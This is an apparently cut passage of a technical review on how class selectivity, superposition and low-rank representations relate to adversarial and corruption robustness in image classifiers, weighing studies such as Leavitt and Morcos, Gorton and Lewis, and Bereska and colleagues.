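The main tests used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Positive values of α, which increase selectivity, reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and accuracy was only about 25% at α = 5. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no loss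 of accuracy.

A network might satisfy the penalty on class selectivity by rotating its representation, so that single units become less selective but combinations of units stay as selective as before. This would matter for robustness, because rotating a linear layer does not change the best attack on it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than rotate the representation.

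They also checked whether encouraging selectivity simply made units inactive. At α = 0.7, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs, even though accuracy had already dropped. The networks had become sparser in that each unit favoured fewer classes, but a single image still activated many units.

### Opposite effects on corruption and attacks

In their follow-up study on robustness, Leavitt and Morcos used the same loss with ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies each of ResNet18 and ResNet20 and five of ResNet50, with a different random seed for each copy.

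Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's mean accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet from 13.5% with ordinary training to 17% at the best setting. Accuracy improved on all 15 types of corruption. Networks with more selective units were more vulnerable to corruption.

The order was reversed under the FGSM and PGD attacks, where more selective networks were more robust. One sentence in the body of the paper gives the opposite order, but this appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the abstract, the heading of that section and the sensitivity measurements described below.

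Changing selectivity made no clear difference on ImageNet-A, perhaps because networks this small would be expected to fail on nearly all of its photographs at any level of selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested the reverse, whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, which improves robustness to corruption by training on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, lowered selectivity, while adversarial training with PGD raised it. These results make it less likely that the main finding is an artifact of the added loss term. However, both methods change much else in a network, so the shift in selectivity could be a by-product of those other changes.

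The PGD training result also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification. If adversarial training purifies a real classifier's units as it does in their model, the units should come to respond to fewer classes.

### Why spreading information could help in one case and hurt in the other

Leavitt and Morcos looked for an explanation at three levels: the whole network, single units and layers.

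The researchers measured the whole network's input-output Jacobian J, the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input value. A small change δ to the image changes the outputs by about Jδ. Less selective networks had larger Jacobians, so small changes could move their outputs further. This helps explain why these networks did worse under attack, but not why they did better on corrupted images. If anything, a larger Jacobian suggests more sensitivity to slight random noise as well. But fog and heavy blur change an image so much that sensitivity to tiny changes may be a poor guide to how well a network handles them.

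The second measurement was of how consistently each unit can be influenced across images. For every unit and image, the researchers calculated the length of the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which indicates how strongly a small change to that image could affect the unit. They then divided the standard deviation of each unit's gradient lengths by their mean. Suppose one unit has gradient lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images, and another has 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both average 1, but the ratio is 0 for the first unit and about 1.7 for the second. An attacker making small changes can influence the first unit on every image but the second on only one.

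In highly selective networks, units' sensitivity to small changes varied more from image to image and between units in the same layer. In less selective networks, most units responded to small changes in most images. Leavitt and Morcos describe this as a larger attack surface, since an attacker can exploit more units on any given image.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both halves of the result. Suppose one network's output depends on four units, and a disturbance can move the output by 0.25 through each. Another network's output depends on 100 units, and a disturbance can move it by 0.02 through each. If the effects have random signs, as they might under corruption, they partly cancel, and the output typically moves by 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 in the first network and 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 in the second. If an attacker can make all the effects point the same way, the output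 moves by 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the first network and 0.02 × 100 = 2 in the second. The second network is therefore more robust on average but more vulnerable in the worst case.

Leavitt and Morcos also measured each layer's effective dimension and found that it was higher in the early layers of less selective networks. Attacked images increased the dimension of the early layers more than corrupted images did. This suggests that attacks work partly by pushing activity into directions that ordinary images rarely use, and that less selective networks may have more of these directions.

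This account is plausible, but Leavitt and Morcos controlled only selectivity. The Jacobian, the variation in sensitivity and the dimension all changed with it, so any of them could be a cause of the difference in robustness or merely accompany it. Low-rank training, which trains networks to use fewer dimensions, tests the role of dimension more directly.

### How strong is the evidence?

The gain is real, based on 20 networks per setting, but at 17% accuracy, ResNet18 still misclassified about five out of six corrupted images.

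Better accuracy on clean images explains little of this gain. In the earlier experiments with the same network and dataset, reducing selectivity raised clean accuracy by at most 4% in relative terms, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 26%.

Clean accuracy is a greater concern for the adversarial result. Encouraging selectivity lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate classifier can look robust because it responds less to its input. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer to every image has a Jacobian of zero and keeps 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any attack, whereas a good network without adversarial training may fall to 0%. The selective networks were far from this extreme at moderate settings, but part of their advantage could have the same cause. The fairest comparison is between networks with equal clean accuracy.

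The attacks were also mild by current standards. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, but it moved only 0.0001 per step. If both numbers are on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the attack would need more than 600 steps to reach the limit. The analysis of dimension used 40 steps, enough to change a pixel by about one brightness level out of 255. Testers now often use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that adjust their own step sizes and include one that needs no gradients.

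Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking and concluded that it does not fully explain the robustness of the selective networks. Gradient masking could still explain some of that robustness, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

Classes are a crude substitute for features, which is the most serious limitation for questions about readable networks. Morcos and colleagues had already noted that they studied selectivity for classes, not features. Suppose a unit detects only outdoor scenes, which appear in every image of half of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. The unit is monosemantic, yet its selectivity index is only 0.34, about the average for an ordinary ResNet18. A polysemantic unit that responds equally to goldfish and school buses, and to nothing else, scores 0.99.

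Encouraging class selectivity may therefore discourage a network from learning simple features that many classes share, such as edges and textures. This probably harms early layers most, because the image has gone through too little processing at that stage for its class to be identified. The results for high selectivity may reflect the effect of forcing a network to separate classes too early more than the effect of having one understandable feature per unit.

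Neither study measured superposition. The adversarial result is consistent with the theory that overlapping features help attackers, but can't confirm it, because units can be unselective even when features don't overlap.

### Later experiments and other ways to make units selective

No replication of the robustness results appears to have been published. The closest later study is *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which Morcos and Leavitt co-authored. It applied the same loss term to ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset. The study measured only accuracy on clean images, but its findings are relevant to interpreting the earlier results.

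Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first pass through the training data and fell over the next few. Suppressing it from the start with a strong penalty (α = −20) reduced accuracy, which did not recover while the penalty stayed on. The same penalty did almost no harm if it started after the first pass. Since Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept their penalty constant throughout training, it could have affected robustness by disturbing this early phase as well as by changing the final representations. Testing networks that received the penalty only later would help separate the two effects.

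Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, made filters (units that each scan the image for one pattern) more selective in the last convolutional layer only. In some rounds of training, a "gate" blocked every filter not assigned to the image's class. The network learned the assignments itself, and similar classes could share filters. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (91.9% versus 91.7%), but it fell by about two points on ImageNet.

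The class-specific filters made attacks easier to detect. Liang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish attacked images from normal ones from the network's activations. With 2,000 training examples, its error rate on PGD attacks was 3.25% for the class-specific network and 4.08% for the ordinary one. However, the attacks were designed to fool the image classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both. Liang and colleagues also report that their method can improve resistance to the attacks themselves, which is consistent with the results of Leavitt and Morcos.

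In ablation tests, the class-specific network could no longer recognise planes after losing the filters assigned to them. An ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. The selective code was less redundant, so the class-specific network was less robust to internal damage, though it may have been more robust to attacks.

*CIFS* (2021) describes a method that adjusts a network's units (channels) for each image, strengthening those that support the likely class and suppressing those that count against it. Combined with adversarial training, it improved ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 5.6 percentage points for cats (from 16.7%) and 3.3 for deer (from 25.5%). This somewhat supports the idea that limiting which units take part makes attacks harder, but the method changes how the network uses its units on each image and doesn't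 necessarily change what they detect.

The clearest contrary result is in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019). Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained filters in the upper layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a bird's head. Their loss rewarded a filter for a single peak of activity at the location of its part and for remaining inactive on other categories. They measured how much an attack had to change an image to fool networks that distinguished birds from random images. The ordinary networks usually withstood larger changes than the interpretable ones.

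Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the interpretable networks relying only on object parts, not texture. When a network uses fewer independent cues to recognize a bird, an attacker has fewer to overcome. The filters were selective for classes as well as parts, so by Leavitt and Morcos's reasoning the networks should have been harder to attack. But the two experiments changed different layers, used different tasks and measured robustness differently. Zhang and colleagues also removed information that the ordinary networks could use. Selectivity may help against attacks only if the network keeps enough separate evidence for each class.

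## Measurements of superposition in adversarially trained image networks

If attackers exploit superposition, networks that learn to resist attacks should have less of it. Two studies have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check this in image classifiers, and their results appear to conflict. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in more robust networks, while Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features a network represents.

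### Why the test runs in reverse

The most direct experiment would change only the overlap between features and then measure robustness, but researchers cannot yet run it outside toy networks. In a network trained on photographs, nobody knows the full set of features or how to control their overlap. Narrowing a layer would crowd the features into fewer dimensions, but it would also reduce the network's capacity for its task.

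Robustness is much easier to control. Researchers can train copies of a network against attacks of different sizes and then compare the copies' internal representations.

Measuring superposition in adversarially trained networks is an indirect test of whether it affects robustness, however accurate the measurements are. During training, a network could become more robust by reducing the overlap between its features, but it could also rearrange the overlaps or raise the thresholds that filter out false signals. Superposition should fall only if reducing it is one of the easier ways to become robust.

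### Reconstruction error in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis studied four versions of ResNet18 that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained against attacks with maximum Euclidean lengths of 1, 3 and 5 respectively. An attack of length 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would change each colour value by about two brightness levels out of 255.

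For each network, they trained SAEs on the outputs of the four main stages, with eight times as many dictionary features as units. The main comparison used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries of the code for each input and set the rest to zero. Any SAE can reconstruct activations better with more features active at once, so fixing k at 8, 16 or 32 made the comparison fairer. They also standardised each network's activations by that network's own mean and standard deviation, because the distributions differed slightly between networks.

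At every value of k, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, for three reasons. At a given size, a network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and it tends to have more of them active on each image. When feature directions are crowded, the SAE also sometimes represents one strong feature as several others, or misses weak ones.

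These are good reasons to expect superposition to raise the error, but other things can raise it too. Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for why the error was lower in the robust networks. They add that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They sorted each layer's principal components by variance and measured how quickly the variance fell. It fell slightly faster in the adversarially trained networks, so their activations had a somewhat lower effective dimension. These networks also had fewer units that responded most to fine detail. An earlier paper, *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial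 Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), reports that adversarial training produced sparser weights of lower rank in small networks.

Activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. In a layer with two standardised units, one fixed direction can capture only half of the variance if the units vary independently, but all of it if they always rise and fall together. Neither case involves superposition, and standardising the units does not remove the difference. An SAE can use different directions for different images, but the correlated units should still be easier to reconstruct.

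If a network kept all its features but squeezed them into fewer dimensions, the features would overlap more, yet the reconstruction error might still fall. The change in dimension that Kong and colleagues measured was small, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the result in ResNet18. Shi and colleagues note that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from the reconstruction error about feature count and interference.

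### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images, averaging over 100,000 images in each case:

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
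| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A TopK SAE never has more than k active features, so the counts of active features must come from the SAEs that the researchers also trained with an activity penalty. In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled the count, while FGSM barely changed it.

An error in the plotting code exaggerated these differences in a figure in the original version of the paper. Gorton and Lewis corrected the figure on 15 September 2025. The correction did not affect the comparison of reconstruction errors.

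The pattern would fit attacks that slightly raise the activations of many interfering features, with the effects building up from layer to layer. It would also fit almost any other account in which attacks push activations in unusual directions, because an SAE may need many dictionary entries to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on. A comparison with random noise of the same size would be useful, because if noise raised the count as much as PGD did, the increase would be little evidence of interference.

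### Effective features across tasks and network sizes

In a broader set of experiments, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Bereska and colleagues used PGD to train simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18. The tasks had two to ten classes and came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The single-layer networks had 8 to 512 hidden units or 8 to 64 convolutional filters, and ResNet-18 ranged from a quarter to twice its base width.

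They trained a separate SAE on each layer, with a dictionary four times the layer's width and a penalty of λ = 0.1, and calculated the number of effective features F from the SAE's activity. In convolutional layers they treated each position in the image as a separate sample, so an edge detector that fires all over an image counts as one feature. They measured F on clean images and on images attacked at the same strength as in training.

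The researchers tested three hypotheses:

- **Universal reduction:** adversarial training lowers F under all conditions. This is what the simple version of the superposition hypothesis predicts.
- **Complexity:** harder tasks shift the effect of adversarial training towards fewer features.
- **Capacity:** larger networks shift it towards more features.

To compare conditions, they fitted a line to F against the attack strength ε and divided its slope by the value of F under ordinary training. For example, if F falls from 100 to 60 as ε rises from 0 to 0.2, the normalised slope is −0.4/0.2 = −2. They then averaged the slopes over layers, giving more weight to layers with more parameters.

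The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. F as much as doubled on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. Each step up in the number of classes (from two to three, five and then ten) lowered the normalised slope by about 0.75 (standard error 0.12). Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets, gave more negative slopes than MNIST, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

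Greater capacity had the opposite effect. Networks with eight units or filters lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes.

ResNet-18 showed both effects. On CIFAR-10, its early layers lost up to half of their effective features, its middle layers changed little, and its deep layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the base width, the expansion in the deep layers disappeared and the reduction in the early layers weakened. At double width, the expansion was very large. The trend with width was strong, but the reported statistics imply that it is based on only four widths.

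### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues explain these results by the ratio of a task's demands to a network's capacity. When the task is simple and the network large, which they call abundance, the network can add features that help it withstand attacks. Under scarcity, when the task is hard or the network small, the network has no room for extra features and drops some of those it has. The remaining features may then overlap less, as the original hypothesis predicted.

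The division within ResNet-18 fits this explanation fairly well. The last stage has eight times as many channels as the first, and by that point the network mainly has to separate ten classes. The researchers instead suggest that early layers may have to drop features because they process simple patterns that attacks can easily exploit with imperceptible changes, while deep layers can safely add more.

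Some results fit neither explanation. With three classes, moderate adversarial training (ε = 0.1) often raised F while stronger training (ε = 0.3) lowered it. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The reduction was greatest in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this.

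A bigger difficulty is that the theory has no independent measure of scarcity. Varying the number of classes in four steps was enough to find a trend, but not to locate the threshold between abundance and scarcity. Without that threshold, the theory could explain either outcome on a new task after the fact.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

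| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Networks | ResNet18 | Small networks, and ResNet-18 at several widths |
| Limit on attacks in training | Overall length of the change | Change to each pixel |
| SAE sparsity | Fixed number of active features | Fixed penalty on activity |
| Dictionary size | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
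| Activations standardised | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Measure of superposition | Reconstruction error | Effective features |
| Effect of adversarial training | Less error | More or fewer features |

The simplest hypothesis that reconciles the results is that ImageNet puts ResNet-18 under scarcity. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 must compute scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. That is about two classes per dimension before counting any other features, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. If task demands are the deciding factor, the deep layers that gained features on CIFAR-10 should gain fewer on ImageNet, or lose some.

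This is plausible but untested. It extends a trend from ten classes to a thousand, and the number of classes is a poor guide to early layers, which mostly detect patterns that many classes share. The network's size is also in some doubt, because Gorton and Lewis give the width of the last stage as 2,048, the standard figure for the larger ResNet50. If that width is right, the last stage would have enough dimensions for the classes alone.

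The two measures could also give conflicting results for the same network, because reconstruction error at fixed sparsity depends heavily on how many features are present in each image, while F depends on how evenly activity is spread over the whole dictionary. Suppose an ordinary network has 100 features, of which 20 are present in each image, and a robust one has 1,000 features, of which five are present in each image. If all features are equally strong and common, F is 100 for the ordinary network and 1,000 for the robust one. A good SAE with k = 8 can represent every feature present in the robust network's images, but has to leave out 12 of the 20 in the ordinary network's. The robust network would then have lower reconstruction error and more effective features.

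The SAE training could also affect the results. If all of a layer's activations double, the SAE's code doubles too. The squared error in its loss then grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles, so a penalty of λ = 0.1 has the same effect as λ = 0.05 had before. Bereska and colleagues found that too weak a penalty can inflate F. If adversarial training enlarged activations in deep layers and shrank them in early ones, F could therefore rise and fall in the observed places without any change in the features. Standardising the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, removes this particular problem.

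Both studies are also limited by their use of SAEs. An SAE can split one feature into several entries, merge several features into one entry, or learn entries that play no part in the network's computation, and its results can change with the random starting weights. Using the same SAE settings for every network helps only if the SAEs work equally well on ordinary and robust networks, and adversarial training might change how well they work.

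A good score does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to apply both measures to the same networks. Researchers could adversarially train ResNet-18 at several widths on subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, then test whether the effect changes direction as the scarcity account predicts.

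### How a robust network could have more features

Robust networks sometimes have a larger effective number of features, which is strong evidence against the simple hypothesis that robustness always comes with less superposition. This finding does not refute the idea that attackers exploit interference, for three reasons.

First, the extra features may not need to overlap. Bereska and colleagues mostly report the effects of adversarial training as changes relative to the ordinary network, so F may still be below the number of units. A layer of 500 units that goes from 100 effective features to 400 can still keep them all at right angles. Large networks on simple tasks, where F rose most consistently, are the most likely to have enough units for this.

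Second, F can rise without any new features. Adversarial training could raise it by making a network rely more evenly on its existing features, without changing their directions.

The third reason is that vulnerability depends on the pattern of overlaps. In the worked example on attacking overlapping features, 102 features shared 51 dimensions with equal overlaps, and an attacker who could change each feature by 0.05 moved a reading by 0.55. Now suppose that 125 features share 50 dimensions as 25 separate pentagons, each in a plane of its own. Every feature overlaps with only four others, two by 0.31 and two by −0.81. The same attacker can then move a reading by only

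0.05 × (1 + 2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.16.

The second network has more features per dimension but is less than a third as vulnerable. This result depends on how the attacker is limited. If the overall length of the change is limited to 0.5, the pentagons are slightly worse, at about 0.79 compared with 0.71.

It is unknown whether adversarial training produces changes of this kind in real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues list the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry as a question for future work, and even an accurate count of features could not answer it.

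### What the measurements leave open about cause

Both studies changed robustness and measured something related to superposition, so neither can show that changing superposition would make a real classifier more or less robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this. They argue from their results that superposition is a likely cause of adversarial examples, but say they cannot tell how much it contributes.

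Even a clear reduction in superposition could be a side effect of dropping features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarially trained toy networks drop features that attacks can easily disrupt, so fewer features share the available dimensions. Such a network might become more robust because it no longer relies on those features, and the reduced overlap might add little to its robustness.

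Bereska and colleagues propose more direct experiments, such as building networks with units that discourage superposition, like the softmax linear unit, and measuring their robustness. This would reverse the design of both studies, though the new units might also affect robustness in other ways. They also suggest training one SAE on an ordinary and an adversarially trained network together, so that both share a dictionary. Researchers could then see whether the robust network keeps the ordinary network's features and adds defensive variants, or replaces the vulnerable features with different ones.

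## Experiments on the number of dimensions a representation uses

Researchers cannot yet control how much features overlap in a real image classifier, but they can control how many dimensions it uses. Several early studies reported that networks using few dimensions resist attacks better, while most later ones found such networks easier to attack. The results may differ partly because the studies changed different things. Removing directions that a task does not need gives an attacker fewer directions to exploit, but packing needed features into fewer directions makes them overlap.

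The studies describe dimension in terms of rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix. A layer's representation is low-rank if its effective dimension is low, and the layer's weights are low-rank if its weight matrix passes on only a few directions of its input. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of these directions.

### Early reports that fewer dimensions help

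*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) trained networks with a penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their activation functions, where small changes to the input have little effect. These networks were typically sensitive to only one direction in input space. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained this way kept over 98% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, compared with under 6% after ordinary training.

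This robustness was probably an illusion. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained similar networks and found that the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of images, so FGSM did not change those images. When they calculated the gradient from a copy of the network with less steep activation functions, accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. They did not have the original networks, so they could not rule out that those differed from their own.

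In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) constrained the representation directly. They trained a low-rank matrix W alongside the network and penalized the difference between a layer's activations and those activations multiplied by W. This penalty is small only if the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Another term kept the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking all its activations. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, with the penalty applied just before the final layer.

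| Network and limit per pixel | Ordinary network | Low-rank network, attacked with its own gradients | Low-rank network, attacked with the ordinary network's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50, 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18, 20/255 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do at least as much damage as one transferred from another network. It did far less damage to the low-rank ResNet-50, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. ResNet-18 shows no such sign, but its robustness gains are much smaller. The attack also seems to have been weak, since the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually falls to about 0% under perturbations of 8/255.

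The gain on random noise is more convincing because it does not depend on gradients. With noise in 40% of the pixels, the penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1%. However, a network with a built-in bottleneck of the same rank was no more robust to attacks than the ordinary network. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training. If they are right, robustness depends on how a network comes to use few dimensions as well as on how many it uses.

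*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the clearest theoretical case for removing dimensions. It considers a linear classifier whose data lies in only a few of the available directions. Removing the part of the classifier's weights outside those directions does not change accuracy on clean data. Robustness to attacks that can change each input value by only a limited amount improves or stays the same, provided that the removal does not spread the weights more evenly over the inputs.

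Suppose a classifier takes 100 input values, but only ten are ever nonzero in real images. It gives each of those ten a weight of 1 and each of the other 90 a weight of 0.1. The 90 small weights don't affect the classifier's score on clean images, so training does little to remove them. An attacker who can change every value by ε can move the score by 10ε through the ten used values and another 9ε through the unused ones. Setting the small weights to zero therefore removes almost half of the attacker's influence without changing the score on clean images.

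The same study trained small networks with penalties that favour sparse, low-rank weights. These penalties made attacks on images of digits and clothing succeed less often, though adversarial training helped more. The strongest low-rank penalty also reduced accuracy on unattacked clothing images from 90.4% to 84.0%.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used the low-rank structure of natural images to improve certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This means they could prove that the classifier's answer stays the same under larger perturbations. Such a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, which can result from gradient masking.

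### Later reports that low rank hurts

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) tested whether low-rank networks are more robust and found no correlation between rank and robustness. Low-rank networks were often less robust than ordinary ones, and sometimes less robust than networks trained to have a high rank.

A possible reason is that low-rank training can leave a network with very uneven singular values. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) measured this unevenness with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. The condition numbers grew sharply when they trained networks with low-rank weights. They argue that some singular values become very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

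To test this, they kept the rank low but also limited the condition number. Their VGG16 networks classified CIFAR-10 images under an FGSM attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full network was 46.4% accurate. Removing half of the parameters by lowering the rank leaves a layer that connects 512 units to 512 others with a rank of about 115. With half removed, accuracy was 38.6% with plain low-rank training and 52.1% with the condition number limited to 1.1. With 80% removed, it was 32.3% with plain training and 37.6% with the same limit.

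Networks of the same size can therefore differ considerably in measured robustness, depending on their singular values. However, FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might narrow these differences.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the danger to the concentration of a matrix's overall size in a few directions. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared weights, so if the overall size of the weights is fixed, a matrix with fewer important directions must stretch inputs more along them. For example, a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has the same overall size as one with four singular values of 5, but the second matrix makes a change along any of its four directions five times as large.

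They tested this on handwritten digits with a penalty that favours low-rank weights, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep their overall size fixed. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the directions that the weights stretched most, and changed the hidden representation more relative to its original length. The relative change matters because a layer that stretched images and attacks equally would be no easier to fool.

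*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* used the same kind of low-rank penalty, and there it appeared to help. However, the penalties in that study could also shrink the weights, which can make a network less sensitive whatever its rank. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, although their networks differed in other ways too.

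Barsbey and colleagues used AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size. They found the same decline in fully connected networks and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, even after dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Many of their broader tests concern a form of weight sparsity in which a few units hold most of a layer's weight. Vision transformers with more concentrated weights were also easier to attack, and the effect persisted under adversarial training and when a network's representations were reused for a new dataset.

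Concentration also made networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Enlarging the weights without concentrating them made ordinary attacks more effective but did not make networks vulnerable to universal ones. An attacker can reuse the same change if the network is sensitive to the same few directions on every image.

### Ten classes in ten, five and two dimensions

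A simple case shows when losing dimensions should matter. Suppose that each of ten classes has a direction of length 1, that an image of class a is represented by w_a, and that the score for class c is w_c·x. An attacker who wants class b to win must close a gap of 1 − w_a·w_b. The shortest change that does this points along w_b − w_a and has length

√((1 − w_a·w_b)/2),

which is half the distance between the two class directions. The table gives this length for the closest pair of classes.

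| Dimensions | Arrangement of the ten classes | Shortest change that switches the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All at right angles | 0.71 |
| 5 | Five opposite pairs | 0.71 |
| 5 | Every pair overlapping by +1/3 or −1/3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Evenly spaced around a circle | 0.31 |

Representing ten classes in five dimensions instead of ten need not bring any of them closer together. If the classes are arranged in pairs that point in opposite directions, each class is as far from its nearest neighbors as before, and further from the other class in its pair. The two classes in a pair never cancel out, because each image belongs to only one class. In two dimensions, no arrangement can keep all ten classes well apart, so a change less than half as long as in five or ten dimensions is enough to move an image's representation from one class to another.

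The network could restore the original distance between classes by making all its activations about 2.3 times as long. If it did so by stretching its input more, it would also magnify the attacker's changes. Packing can therefore make a network more vulnerable by leading it to use larger singular values.

Adding 90 directions that contain no information about the classes would not change any number in the table if the classifier ignored them. If it gave them nonzero weights, they would only help the attacker. We therefore cannot infer much about robustness from the number of dimensions without knowing how many features the task needs.

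Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks roughly fit this picture, since they became easier to attack as more classes shared each dimension. But once classes had to share dimensions, networks with five dimensions withstood attacks better than those with two, even with the same ratio of classes to dimensions.

### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also tested their theory on photographs. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the classifier, with one to five classes per dimension. They used vision transformers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which has too few labelled images to train a transformer from scratch.

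For each successful attack from class s to class t, the theory predicts that the score of every other class c also changes, in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). The researchers compared this prediction with the effect of the pixel changes on each class's score, according to the gradients. They left out classes s and t, for which the two would match automatically.

When classes overlap heavily, an attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the scores for horse and ship in a predictable way. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects of this kind fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. It also fell from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10, from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet.

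Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a successful attack has to move the representation at least partly along w_t − w_s. In a plane, that alone would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 if the classes were evenly spaced and the attack's direction were otherwise random. The measured 0.89 is well above this, but part of the correlation's decline in wider bottlenecks comes from the larger number of directions available to the attack.

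More importantly, the correlation measures whether attacks follow the geometry of the classes, not how often they succeed. The researchers report accuracy in an appendix, for CIFAR-10 and PGD attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel:

| Dimensions | Mean overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
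| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Accuracy under attack hardly changed, even though the overlap grew fivefold and clean accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. It was a slightly larger share of clean accuracy with two dimensions (20%) than with ten (15%).

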